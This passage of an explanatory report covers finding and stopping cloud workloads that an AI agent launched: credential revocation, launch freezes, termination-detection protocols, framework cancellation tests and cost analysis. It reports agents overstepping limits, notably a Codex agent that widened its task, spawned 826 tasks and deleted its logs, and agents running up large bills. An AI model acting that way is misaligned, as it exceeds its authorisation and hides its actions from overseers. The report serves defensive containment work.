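| AWS: revoke a role's sessions | Within minutes | No |
| AWS: deny the role everything | Within minutes | Yes |
| Google Cloud: disable the service account | Immediately | Yes, until someone enables it again |
| Azure: remove a direct role assignment | Usually up to 10 minutes | Yes |
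| Azure: remove the identity from a group | Up to several hours | Yes, once the cached tokens have expired |

It's better to remove an Azure identity's role assignments before deleting the identity, because some services keep accepting its existing tokens after deletion.

### When legitimate services share the role

Cutting off a role also cuts off everything else that uses it. If the agent attached the company's standard application role to its machine, denying that role could stop a payment system that uses the same role. Mogull calls a blanket denial the fastest option but also a quick way to break an application. Revoking sessions also affects every machine with the role, and the legitimate machines have to wait for new credentials.

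An operator may still decide to accept the outage, because a few hours without payments may do less harm than letting an unknown workload read every customer's records. But the decision is partly up to whoever runs the payment system, who may be hard to reach at short notice. A narrower denial can block the workload's access to the records without interrupting payments.

On AWS, the operator can deny a single session name within a role. For an EC2 machine, that name is the instance ID, so a policy that denies the agent's two instance IDs should keep working after 20:00 without affecting other machines that use the role. It should also block copies of the two machines' credentials, since the copies belong to the same sessions. AWS warns that the session name can change when one role assumes another, so the policy can't be relied on to block a machine that assumes a second role.

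AWS also lets administrators deny access based on the source identity, a label that follows a session from one role to the next. This works well against the agent's own sessions if an administrator set up the label in advance, but not against its virtual machines, because their credentials don't carry the label.

If only one resource is at risk, the operator can deny the shared role access to that resource alone, for example with a policy on the customer database's backup bucket. The payment system would keep working as long as it didn't need the backups.

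Mogull describes another method for credentials copied from a legitimate machine. The operator adds a private connection between the company's virtual network and an AWS service, then denies requests that don't come from that network. The legitimate machine keeps working, but the copied credentials fail outside the network. The method doesn't help against the agent's own machines if they are on the same network. It will also break the application unless each AWS service the application needs has a private connection.

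The operator can also move the legitimate services to a new role and then deny the old one. When Mogull tried this, the application kept failing because it was still using the old role's credentials from memory. On EC2, an application can take about six hours to pick up new ones. Restarting each application after the move should solve this, but someone has to know which ones to restart.

Google Cloud and Azure give the operator less precise control when workloads share an identity. On Google Cloud, a deny policy can limit what a service account may do, but it applies to every workload that uses the account. On Azure, the operator can detach a user-assigned identity from the agent's machine and leave it on the others, but any token the machine already has stays valid until it expires. In such cases it may be better to isolate and terminate the agent's workloads quickly and accept that a copied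 token could keep working for a while.

### Isolating the network and preserving evidence

Network isolation blocks actions that denying cloud permissions doesn't, such as uploads to an outside website or logins to another company's service. On AWS, the usual method is to replace a machine's security group (a set of rules about permitted connections) with one that permits none. Connections already open may survive the change. Rules on the subnet (the machine's part of the network) can cut those too, but they also affect the other machines there.

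Step 4 is still necessary after a machine is isolated. The metadata service is local to the machine, so the machine can still receive new credentials. No change to the machine's network affects credentials that have already been copied off it.

Some workloads are hard to isolate. A Lambda function normally runs on a network that AWS manages, and a CI job may run on one of GitHub's machines, so it's simpler to end the run. Kubernetes has network policies for pods, but they have no effect unless the cluster's networking software supports them. The operator can't isolate the server that runs the cron job without cutting off the other teams that use it.

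Responders have to collect evidence before terminating the workloads because deletion on a cloud platform often removes more than people expect. AWS's *Delete your Auto Scaling infrastructure* (2026) says that deleting an Auto Scaling group terminates its machines and deletes their logs, data and volumes. Anyone who wants to keep a machine has to detach it from the group first.

The most useful evidence from a virtual machine is usually a snapshot of each disk, along with the machine's launch settings. Stopping the machine erases its memory, so an investigator who needs to know what was running has to capture the memory first. For the function, the operator should save the code and the configuration, including the list of triggers. The Deployment's definition and the cron table are short text files that take seconds to copy.

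How many snapshots to keep is a matter of judgment. Fifty identical machines that an agent started for a test run probably don't need fifty sets of snapshots, and copying them all would leave them running longer. If the agent's behavior is unexplained, it makes sense to keep snapshots of one machine from each group and of any machine whose log entries look different from the rest.

### Terminating machines that resist deletion

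The last step can fail because cloud platforms let customers protect important machines from accidental deletion, and that protection also blocks deletions the operator intends.

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. Intruders with stolen credentials had cryptocurrency miners running within 10 minutes of getting into a customer's account. They created 14 Auto Scaling groups, each set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999. They also turned on termination protection, which responders must turn off before they can terminate an EC2 machine.

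The 14 groups were set to start with 20 machines each, or 280 altogether, and could grow to 999 each, or 13,986. AWS doesn't say how many machines ran, and the limits on each customer's account may have kept the number far lower. A responder who terminated 280 machines but left the groups alone could have expected the groups to launch 280 replacements. Dealing with the groups first would have taken 14 changes.

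People carried out this campaign, and AWS doesn't mention an AI agent. But an agent could create the same obstacles with no bad intent. If a company's template for production machines turns on termination protection, any test machine an agent launches from that template will have it too.

Termination protection on one machine can also keep unprotected machines running. According to AWS's *Change instance termination protection*, if one request covers several machines and any of them is protected, AWS doesn't terminate any of the requested machines in the same Availability Zone, which is a separate group of data centers within a Region. In each of the other zones, the requested machines terminate normally unless one of them is also protected. A script that sends one large request and then checks only a few of the machines could therefore miss that every requested machine in a zone is still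 running.

The operator can usually shut down machines in an Auto Scaling group by setting the group's size to zero, without changing each machine, because termination protection doesn't stop a group from terminating its own machines when it shrinks. Scale-in protection, a separate setting described in AWS's *Use instance scale-in protection to control instance termination*, does prevent this, so the operator may have to turn it off as well. For machines outside any group, the operator has to remove termination protection first. AWS states that Spot Instances can't have termination protection, but it also reports, in its account of the mining campaign, that the intruders applied it to every machine they launched.

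AWS has also offered deletion protection for the groups themselves since January 2026 (*EC2 Auto Scaling Introduces New Mechanisms for Group Deletion Protection*, 2026). The stricter level blocks every attempt to delete the group, and the other allows deletion only when the group is empty. AWS's *Configure deletion protection for your Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling resources* says that operators can still suspend a protected group's processes, change its size and terminate individual machines. An operator can therefore shut down the group's machines immediately and get permission to delete the group later. Until the group is deleted, its maximum size should stay at zero, because anyone who raises its size again will start new machines from the agent's template.

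## How can anyone know that nothing is left running?

An operator can terminate every workload on the list and still not know whether another one exists. Scanning again and finding nothing doesn't rule this out, because a workload can start in a place the operator has already checked. An empty scan is much stronger evidence once nothing new can start, but work may still be waiting in a queue, and on some services the operator cannot check for it.

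### Two correct scans that miss a workload

Suppose an operator who hasn't frozen launches checks two AWS Regions, A and B, five minutes apart.

| Time | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| 16:30 | The operator scans and finds nothing | One workload is running |
| 16:32 | A new workload starts | The workload here launches the one in A |
| 16:33 | The new workload is running | The original workload ends |
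| 16:35 | The new workload is still running | The operator scans and finds nothing |

Each scan was correct for its Region at the time. Together they suggest that nothing was running, but at least one workload was running at every moment between 16:30 and 16:35.

Scanning again may not help. Suppose the workload in A launches another in B at 16:37 and ends at 16:38, and the one in B launches another in A at 16:42 and ends at 16:43. Scans of A at 16:40 and B at 16:45 also find nothing, making four empty scans in a row even though something was running throughout. A batch job that processes a few minutes of data and passes the rest to whichever Region has cheap capacity could easily do this without being designed to avoid detection.

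Faster scans shrink the gap but don't close it. The company that has to make 3,000 listings would need five minutes at ten listings a second, the same gap as in the table. Even two scans in quick succession can miss a handoff. In an example from Zhu and Wang, one provider reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another reports an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message, so both reports are true while the work is still active.

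### Counting messages in transit

Computer scientists call this problem distributed termination detection. A computation that spans many machines has finished only when every process is idle and no message that could wake one is still in transit. The classic methods therefore account for messages as well as processes.

Dijkstra and Scholten's method is for a computation that starts in one process and spreads as processes send each other work. The receiver acknowledges every message. If a message wakes an idle process, that process withholds its acknowledgment until it is idle again and has received acknowledgments for everything it sent. When the first process has received all its acknowledgments, the whole computation is over.

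An agent's descendants spread in the same way, but virtual machines and functions don't normally send such acknowledgments to whatever launched them. The last acknowledgments would also have to reach the agent's own process, which the operator may have already killed. A team could build acknowledgments into its own software beforehand, but it can't add them during an incident.

Mattern's method counts messages, which works even if they arrive out of order. Suppose each Region counted the launch requests it had sent and received. At 16:30, Region A would have counted zero of each. At 16:35, Region B would have counted one sent and none received. The total sent and total received don't match, so the operator would know that something was missing.

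The totals can match while a workload is still running. Suppose the workload in A launches a third one in B at 16:33, which ends at 16:34. Region B's counts at 16:35 are one sent and one received, and Region A's counts, collected at 16:30, are both zero. Both totals are one, but the workload in A is still running. To catch this, one of Mattern's methods collects the counts twice and accepts the result only if all four totals are equal. Here the second round would give two sent and two received, so the operator would know that the computation had continued.

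These methods assume that an idle process wakes only when it receives a message, but a cron job wakes at a set time. They also wait for the whole computation to become idle, and a company's cloud accounts are never entirely idle. The payment system, for example, should still be running after the agent's work has stopped, so the operator needs a test that excludes such systems.

### One scan after the freeze takes effect

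With a launch freeze in place, one complete scan that finds nothing is enough to show that nothing is still running. If the freeze is in effect everywhere by 16:29 and the operator starts scanning at 16:30, any workload still running at the end of the scan must have started before 16:29. It was therefore already running when the operator checked its location, and a complete scan would have found it. In the two-Region example, AWS would have refused the request at 16:32, and the two empty scans would have correctly shown that nothing was running.

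The argument fails if the freeze has exceptions, such as the service-linked role that Auto Scaling uses, or if the operator's list of places is incomplete. The operator also has to look for triggers before lifting the freeze, because any that remain can start work again as soon as the freeze ends.

The freeze must also have taken effect, since it can be saved without being enforced. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) show how large this gap can be in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They built a system on 16 AWS machines in which eight gateways controlled an agent's calls to file and database services. When the operator withdrew the agent's authority, an identity server notified two receivers, each of which was supposed to update four gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways.

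That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation looked successful from the sender's side. But its four gateways kept accepting calls, and 112 of the 225 test calls created files or database rows after the revocation. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in all 30 when the researchers rebuilt the system and repeated the experiment. When they removed the block and the gateways received the update, no calls succeeded.

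The result shows that almost half the calls can still work after a revocation has been acknowledged. The 49.78% doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers assigned 112 of the calls to the four cut-off gateways in advance. Nor is the result evidence of a fault in AWS's permissions system, since the researchers tested their own gateways and AWS supplied only the machines.

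Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent that could choose its next call after seeing the result of the last one. When all the gateways had the update, they refused all 31 further calls the agent made. When some didn't have it, 344 calls got through, and 145 of them changed something.

They consider a revocation complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed enforcement, and a separate check of the affected services has found no effects during a set period. Even then, the conclusion covers only the gateways, calls and period specified beforehand.

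For a launch freeze, the equivalent of a gateway's confirmation is a refused launch. The operator can try to start a small machine in each account and Region, under an identity that the freeze should cover. Each needs its own test because a refusal in Frankfurt doesn't show that the freeze works in Ohio. If a launch succeeds, the freeze isn't working there, and the operator has to terminate the new machine.

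It also makes sense to wait between the last successful refusal test and the scan. A platform may have accepted a launch request just before the freeze and still be creating the machine, and the audit log entry may appear several minutes late. If the operator saves the freeze at 16:00 and gets refusals in every Region by 16:06, scanning at 16:30 allows for both delays. The operator should then search the log for any successful launch after 16:06, which would mean that the freeze has a gap.

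### Withdrawing one grant of authority

Zhu and Wang propose a test for a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original grant from which an agent and its descendants get their authority. After that grant is withdrawn, the system is quiescent for that root when no remaining work can use the grant to take a new action at any of the services covered, even if other work continues.

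The protocol starts with a cut, which is a permanent entry in a central ledger that marks the grant as no longer valid. From then on, nobody can use the grant to issue, delegate or enlarge authority. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit that depend on the grant. The cut doesn't stop work that has already been authorized, so a task the agent queued a minute earlier can still run.

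Each service then puts up a fence, which refuses any further action that relies on the withdrawn grant. The service checks at the moment it would accept the action, so it doesn't matter whether the sender has heard about the cut. Some actions will arrive after the cut but before the fence. The service has already accepted those, and the protocol doesn't try to undo them, but each one needs a receipt. If $b_p$ is the point in service $p$'s own log at which the fence went up, every accepted action $k$ that relied on the grant must satisfy

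$$k \prec b_p$$

where $\prec$ means "comes earlier in the log". Because each service uses only its own log, the protocol never has to compare clocks on different systems.

The last part is accounting for work in transit. Every message between services has a unique ID. Let $S$ be the IDs that the senders recorded, $T$ the IDs on the list fixed at the cut, and $D$ the IDs for which there is exactly one recorded outcome. The message may have become a task at a known service, met a fence, or expired. The accounts close only if

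$$S = T = D$$

Comparing IDs avoids the problem with matching totals, because two different messages can't cancel each other out. In the three-workload example, the request from B to A and the one from A to B would have different IDs, and each would need its own outcome.

Suppose a worker process handles tasks for both the agent and the payments team. If a task started under the agent's grant but the payments team's grant is sufficient for it, the protocol can switch the task to the payments team's grant in a single recorded step. The switch covers only the same remaining work and allows no wider effects. If the task needed both grants, withdrawing the agent's grant ends it. Without the recorded switch, someone could keep the agent's work going by relabeling it as the payments team's.

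The protocol then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has a fence, every piece of work has an acceptable outcome, and the messages balance.
- **Not quiescent:** there is evidence of something specific that is still live, such as an open task or a message with no outcome.
- **Indeterminate:** nobody has found anything live, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

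If one service has live work and another can't be reached, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one confirmed case of live work is enough to rule out quiescence. Waiting or retrying alone never changes a verdict of "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent". If a service offers no reliable status query, fence, expiry time or final receipt, the verdict stays "indeterminate" permanently, because the service can look the same from outside whether or not work remains, and no method could tell the difference.

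A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't mean every machine is off, so the operator needs the scan as well. The verdict also doesn't undo anything that happened before the fences were in place.

Today's cloud platforms don't have fences of this kind. A workload's credentials identify its role, not the grant the agent received at 14:00, so a storage service can't detect that the grant is no longer valid. The closest available option is to deny the role all access, which is cruder because it also blocks any legitimate workloads that share the role.

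### What the 17 test cases showed

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases. Five of them compare what happens to a late action, one already scheduled when the operator tried to stop it. In each, a separate worker process confirmed that the action was scheduled. The controller then asked the worker to cancel, and the worker acknowledged the request but then attempted the action anyway. The cases differed in what else the controller had done.

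| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The order of events was the same each time, so the fence explains the difference. The cut alone wasn't enough because it prevents only new grants of authority, and this action already had the authority it needed.

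The fence also blocked late actions in two further cases. In one, the system restarted after the fence went up. In the other, a process tried to act on data it had loaded before the cut. Two cases with missing evidence correctly came out as "indeterminate".

All 17 cases had the expected result. A separately written checker gave the same result in every case and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

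The test used a ledger stored in a local file, and the actions were harmless records. It involved no real cloud provider, network request or credential. The test is good evidence that the protocol's logic works and that a program can carry it out, but it didn't address whether AWS or GitHub could supply the fences and receipts the protocol needs. The small number of cases matters less than the lack of a real provider, because the order of events was fixed and repeating the cases would probably have given the same results.

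### Tool calls that finish after a cancellation

An agent can also launch something after its own software has reported that the agent has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Each test started a tool call, cancelled it or let its deadline pass, and checked whether the tool's effect still happened after the framework had reported the stop. The tests used no language model because they examined only how the framework handles a call in progress.

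| Framework | Effect after a reported cancellation? | Effect after a reported timeout? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | No, but see below |
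| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |

In each of the six frameworks, a tool still took effect after cancellation in at least one setup. Usually this happened because the tool ran on a separate thread, which continued after the main program had moved on. Python tools written so that the program can interrupt them while they wait stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, a JavaScript framework, even tools written that way finished their work after cancellation.

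Timeouts varied more. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the effect had happened, then reported the timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a timeout on any tool it couldn't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but makes the limit obvious. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program.

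Khan found similar behavior in Temporal, a system that runs long jobs and records each step so that the jobs can survive a crash. A step that blocked without reporting back finished its work after the cancellation, while one that sent regular progress signals received the cancellation and stopped. Steps that ran past their deadline could still take effect.

These were local tool calls that only added an entry to a log in the same program. Khan launched no cloud workloads, and the tests don't show how often this happens in real use. But a launch request is also a tool call. Suppose an operator cancels an agent at 14:20:00 and the framework confirms it a second later, while a thread is still preparing a request to start a virtual machine. If the request reaches the platform at 14:20:04 and the launching credential still works, the machine will start. A scan at 14:20:02 would miss it. An operator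 should therefore start checking when the framework confirms the cancellation, and should still revoke the credential.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to release. One safeguard is a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system "halts model output within 35 seconds" of a decision to stop or pause a job.

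A job that uses a model has to keep requesting output from it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, when someone stops a job, OpenAI's Control Room system marks it as terminated, and the software that runs the model then rejects the job's requests. The rejections can take up to 35 seconds to begin because earlier permission checks are cached, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that Control Room covers until service is restored.

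This works like a fence, because the check takes place at the service the job depends on and needs no cooperation from the job. But it protects only the service that produces model output. A virtual machine converting an archive doesn't need model output, and neither does a cron job or a function that deletes old files. In the 14:00 example, a halt ordered at 14:20:00 would have stopped the agent's model output by 14:20:35, but the function would still have run at 14:25.

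A workload that queries the model for instructions at each step would stop receiving them if its requests went through the same system, but its machine would stay on and keep its role. OpenAI also keeps models in sandboxed environments during research, which should limit what they can launch. An agent with access to a company's cloud account has no such limit unless the company adds one.

The 35 seconds also matter for the timing of a scan. A model that is still producing output can issue launch requests, so a scan that starts before the halt takes effect can miss new workloads, just like a scan that starts before a launch freeze.

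### The example at 17:00

An operator can use the three verdicts without the full protocol, which would require signed evidence from every service. Suppose that by 17:00 the operator has worked through the shutdown steps and has the following evidence about the agent's workloads.

| Place | Evidence at 17:00 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Refused test launches in every account and Region, an empty scan afterward, and a denied role with no sign of other credentials | Quiescent |
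| Kubernetes | The Deployment and pods are gone, but an outside service may still accept a copied pod token | Indeterminate |
| GitHub | The workflow file is gone from the default branch, but nobody has checked the other branches | Indeterminate |
| Shared server | The agent's cron line is disabled, but a command it started earlier is still running | Not quiescent |

The overall verdict is "not quiescent" because the command on the shared server is still running. When that command ends, the verdict changes to "indeterminate", and the operator can settle the GitHub question by reading the files on the other branches.

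Waiting may be enough to rule out further use of the pod token. If the operator knows that the token expires at 17:30 and that the outside service enforces the expiry, they can be sure the token no longer works a few minutes after 17:30, which allows for differences between clocks. If nobody knows when the token expires, an hour without suspicious calls isn't enough, because the token may still be valid.

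## What does missing one workload cost?

The harm from missing one workload depends mostly on whether it can launch others. A workload that can't does a limited amount of harm each hour until someone finds it, but one that can may rebuild what the operator has just shut down. For many workloads, the compute bill is the smallest part of the harm, though it is the easiest to measure.

### Four kinds of cost

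A missed workload can run up a bill, keep reading data, keep changing systems, and launch more workloads. The bill grows by about the same amount every hour, but the other harms don't grow as steadily.

The function in the 14:00 example computes for less than ten minutes a day, so it would probably cost a few cents. But suppose each run copies 1,000 customer records to an outside service. If the company has 100,000 customers, the function will have copied all their records by its hundredth run after the revocation, at 22:40 that evening. Finding it at 18:00 instead of midnight would keep many of those records from being copied. After the hundredth run, only new or changed records are left to copy, so finding the function on Wednesday instead of the following Monday would make little difference.

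The damage from changes to systems can grow with time. If each run instead overwrites ten records, the damage grows by 2,880 records a day. The company can repair it from a backup made before the function existed, but if it keeps backups for 30 days, the last clean copy is gone after about a month and the damage becomes permanent.

### A missed launcher

Suppose that at 17:00 the operator misses a machine that costs $50 an hour, and nobody finds it until 01:00. If the machine can't launch anything, it costs $400. If it starts one copy of itself every hour, and each copy does the same, there will be 256 machines by 01:00, at a total cost of $12,750. Limits on the account would probably stop the growth before then, and most software doesn't need to copy itself.

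Even without such growth, a missed workload that can start others can undo the clean-up. Suppose the operator cleans up everything except the CI workflow, whose job is allowed to start machines. If the job starts a new set that night, the operator has to repeat the clean-up in the morning.

A launch freeze only postpones this, so before lifting it, the operator should be more certain of having found the workloads that can launch others than of having found the rest. The operator can't read the permissions of a workload they haven't found, but they can list every identity in the company's accounts that is allowed to launch workloads and check what each has done since 14:00. That list is usually much shorter than the list of workloads.

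*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on July 10, 2026, someone asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check a user interface. The agent expanded the job into backend and release work and started 826 child tasks, which used an estimated $78,000 of model input and output. That is about $94 per task, so the total was high mainly because there were so many tasks. The agent also deleted most of its logs, which would make the tasks harder to trace later.

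### The chance of missing at least one

Suppose the agent has 40 workloads, and the operator's search finds each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

So a search that has a 98% chance of finding each workload is more likely than not to miss at least one, and it misses 0.8 workloads on average. To reduce the chance of missing any to 5%, the search would need a 99.87% chance of finding each workload.

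A second search helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Each workload then has a 0.04% chance of being missed by both searches, and the chance that this happens to any of the 40 falls to 1.6%. If there isn't time to search twice for every workload, the operator can search twice for just the launchers. With three launchers among the 40, one search has a 5.9% chance of missing at least one of them, and two independent searches have a 0.12% chance.

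But real misses are often related. An operator who leaves out a Region misses every workload in it. The table compares independent misses with two other cases in which any given workload still has a 98% chance of being on the operator's final list.

| How misses happen | Chance of missing anything | Average number missed when that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each workload separately | 55% | 1.4 |
| A whole Region at a time, with 8 workloads in each of 5 Regions | 9.6% | 8.3 |
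| All 40 together, for instance because the operator doesn't know about the account | 2% | 40 |

Searches miss an average of 0.8 workloads in every row. When misses are related, more searches find everything, but the incomplete ones miss many more workloads. A missed group of eight is also more likely to include a launcher than a single missed workload is. If three of the 40 workloads are launchers, spread at random, the chance is about 50% for the group and 7.5% for the single workload.

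A second search that uses the same list will miss the same Region. It's better to use a different method, and the operator already has both the log trace and the inventory.

Comparing the trace with the inventory also gives a rough estimate of how many workloads both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. Suppose the trace finds 30 of the agent's workloads and the inventory finds 32, with 24 on both lists, for a total of 38 different workloads. The trace found 24 of the inventory's 32, or three quarters. If it also found three quarters of all the agent's workloads, there are about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40, which suggests that both methods missed two. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same workloads, as they would if they relied on the same incomplete list of accounts.

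The 98% is an assumption, and operators should be wary of assuming that their own searches find as many. They can test a search by having a colleague launch harmless workloads in unannounced places and counting how many it finds. The test has to be fairly large, because even if the search finds all 40 test workloads, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 93%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 98% would take 149 test workloads with no misses.

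### The cost of late discovery

Counting only the bill, a missed workload costs its hourly price multiplied by the hours until someone discovers it. The hours often matter more than the price, and they depend on what leads someone to notice the workload.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the data in AWS's cost reports can be up to 24 hours old. AWS Budgets, which sends alerts when spending passes a limit, uses the same delayed data. The audit log shows a workload's launch within minutes.

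In the table's example, a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), which companies use to run AI models, starts at 14:05 on a Friday and costs $50 an hour. Real prices vary widely between types of machine.

| What leads to the discovery | Hours running | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An alert on the launch itself, with a response within half an hour | 0.5 | $25 |
| A billing alert after the full 24-hour delay, with an immediate response | 24 | $1,200 |
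| The same billing alert, which nobody reads until Monday at 09:05 | 67 | $3,350 |
| A bill 30 days later | 720 | $36,000 |

If all 40 of the agent's workloads were machines like this and the search missed 0.8 of them on average, the expected loss with a 24-hour delay would be 0.8 × $1,200 = $960. But when misses come a whole Region at a time, as in the earlier table, there is usually no loss, and in about one case in ten the loss is $9,600 or more.

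A workload on a cheap machine could run up a large bill by calling an expensive model, without a warning from AWS's tool for detecting unusual costs. AWS bills the use of Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, its service for AI models, as a Marketplace purchase, and the tool doesn't cover Marketplace charges. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* describes a customer who received a $30,000 invoice for using Claude this way.

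Even large costs can go unnoticed for months. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project and nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages about $12,000 a day.

In *Tell me your surprise AWS bill story*, Berry recalls a previous employer that spent $80,000 in two weeks, or about $238 an hour, on GPU machines it had left on. Smaller charges can last longer. In a reply to the same post, Mike Young describes paying $50 a month for almost two years for a side project he had already shut off. He paid just under $1,200 in total, about as much as the $50-an-hour machine costs in one day.

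### The DN42 case

The best-known bill of this kind came from an AI agent's attempt in May 2026 to scan DN42, a hobby network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is an account by a member of the network. On May 9 the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, saying that its user wanted an index of the network and that its AWS key would expire the following week. About a day later the operator shut the agent down and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

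According to InfoQ, the agent decided the job needed five m8g.12xlarge virtual machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers (which spread traffic between machines) and Lambda functions. Members of the network thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

Running five such machines for 24 hours would cost about $240 at the list price of roughly $2 an hour each, less than 4% of the total bill. According to Kelly, who reviewed the case for the software company Waxell, the operator blamed the bill on repeated deployments of the same CloudFormation template, each of which created duplicate machines and other resources. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, adds that the agent redeployed the template whenever it hit an error.

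That explanation is plausible. If the machines alone accounted for the bill, about 27 copies of the original five would have had to run all day, but load balancers, functions and network traffic presumably made up some of the difference. Kelly points out that the figures come from Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own statements, and that outsiders can't verify them. Cross also mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so Cross's account of the Codex agent should be treated with some caution.

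The operator wrote on DN42's site, "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high and much charges on card". The operator mentioned stopping only the agent, which wouldn't have removed the machines. Each deployment had presumably created a separate group of resources, so deleting the latest group would have left the earlier ones in place.

The average cost was $272 an hour. If the copies built up evenly through the day, the rate at the end would have been about twice that, or $544. An operator who then stopped the agent but found and shut down only half the copies would have kept paying about $272 an hour, which adds up to the original bill again every day.

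### Fast spending and survival after revocation

The DN42 case shows an agent spending quickly and launching workloads repeatedly, but it doesn't show a workload surviving a revocation. The agent was still active while the bill grew, and the published accounts don't describe machines that kept running after the operator withdrew the agent's access.

The Codex case is similar, as is one that *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company found a corrupted value in a ledger and kept trying to fix it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Revoking the agent's access quickly could well have prevented most of those charges, since the agent was making the calls itself.

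InfoQ also reports that a three-person agency whose usual bill was $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had copied the agency's access keys from a virtual machine and used them to run AI models. Revoking the stolen keys would have stopped the attackers.

Young's side project is the closest example of the problem. Young couldn't log in to the AWS account because it was tied to an email address that no longer existed, but the account kept generating charges. No AI agent was involved, and Young doesn't say what was still running. Young stopped the payments only by cancelling the credit card, which doesn't necessarily stop the workload.

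None of these cases documents a workload that an AI agent launched and that kept running after someone revoked the agent's credential. The platforms' own documentation leaves little doubt that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often. A company may not recognize such a workload when it finds one, since it would look like any other forgotten machine.

### Stopping a legitimate workload by mistake

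A more thorough search also finds more workloads that nobody can explain. Many of them will be legitimate, and stopping a legitimate workload can do more harm than missing one that the agent launched.

A billing error at AWS in July 2026 showed how this can happen. According to The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering* (2026), a faulty configuration change caused AWS to display inflated cost estimates for about 34 hours, starting on the evening of July 16. The false figures triggered budget and anomaly alerts. Some customers saw obviously wrong estimates of more than a quadrillion dollars, but others saw sharp increases that were plausible.

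One customer, quoted in The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*, wrote that they had "panicked and destroyed everything on this account". N2WS's *AWS's Billing Bug* (2026) says some teams caused their own downtime by deleting resources, although AWS never charged anyone the false amounts. The technology site tbreak notes that companies with automated responses to cost alerts could, in theory, also have paused working services.

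An operator who gets a cost alert should look for a matching launch in the audit log before stopping anything, because a new machine normally leaves an entry there and a false estimate doesn't.

For a workload that is still in doubt, let $p$ be the probability that it belongs to the agent. Let $L$ be the harm of leaving it running if it does, and $S$ the harm of stopping it if it doesn't. Leaving it costs $pL$ on average, and stopping it costs $(1-p)S$. The operator should stop it when

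$$pL > (1-p)S, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{S}{S+L}$$

The right-hand side of the second form is a threshold that varies greatly with what the workload might be. The harms in this table are invented.

| Doubtful workload | Harm of leaving it ($L$) | Harm of stopping it ($S$) | Stop if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test machine | $1,200 | $100 | 8% |
| A machine that may run the payment system | $1,200 | $50,000 | 98% |
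| The same machine, if it can also launch others | $30,000 | $50,000 | 63% |
| The same machine, if it is copying customer records | $500,000 | $50,000 | 9% |

The operator can often pause a machine for ten minutes before deciding whether to terminate it, which does less harm. If the pause would cost the payment system $500, the threshold in the second row falls from 98% to 29%, and a complaint from the payments team would quickly show that the payment system needs the machine.

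Asking the likely owner costs even less. If a machine costs $50 an hour and has an even chance of being the agent's, waiting an hour for an answer wastes $25 on average. Waiting makes much less sense if the machine may be copying records, because most of the harm could happen within that hour.

The rule also helps when there are too many doubtful workloads to ask about. Suppose 400 test machines are unexplained, and the operator thinks about 8 of them are the agent's. For any one machine, $p$ is 2%, well below the 8% threshold, so stopping all 400 would do more harm than good. But if only 20 were created after 14:00, and the agent didn't alter any older machines, all 8 must be among those 20. For each of the 20, $p$ is now 40%, so the operator should stop them and leave the other 380 running.

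## Can work be launched so that it stops with the agent?

Most work can be launched so that it stops with the agent, if the operator sets this up before the agent launches anything. None of the five workloads in the 14:00 example has a setting that ties its lifetime to the launching credential. The operator has to create that link by controlling where the agent may launch work, which identities it may attach, who makes the launch request and how long the work may run. Each control fails to cover some workloads, and nearly all of them fail to cover the cron job on the shared server.

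### A separate account, project or namespace for each task

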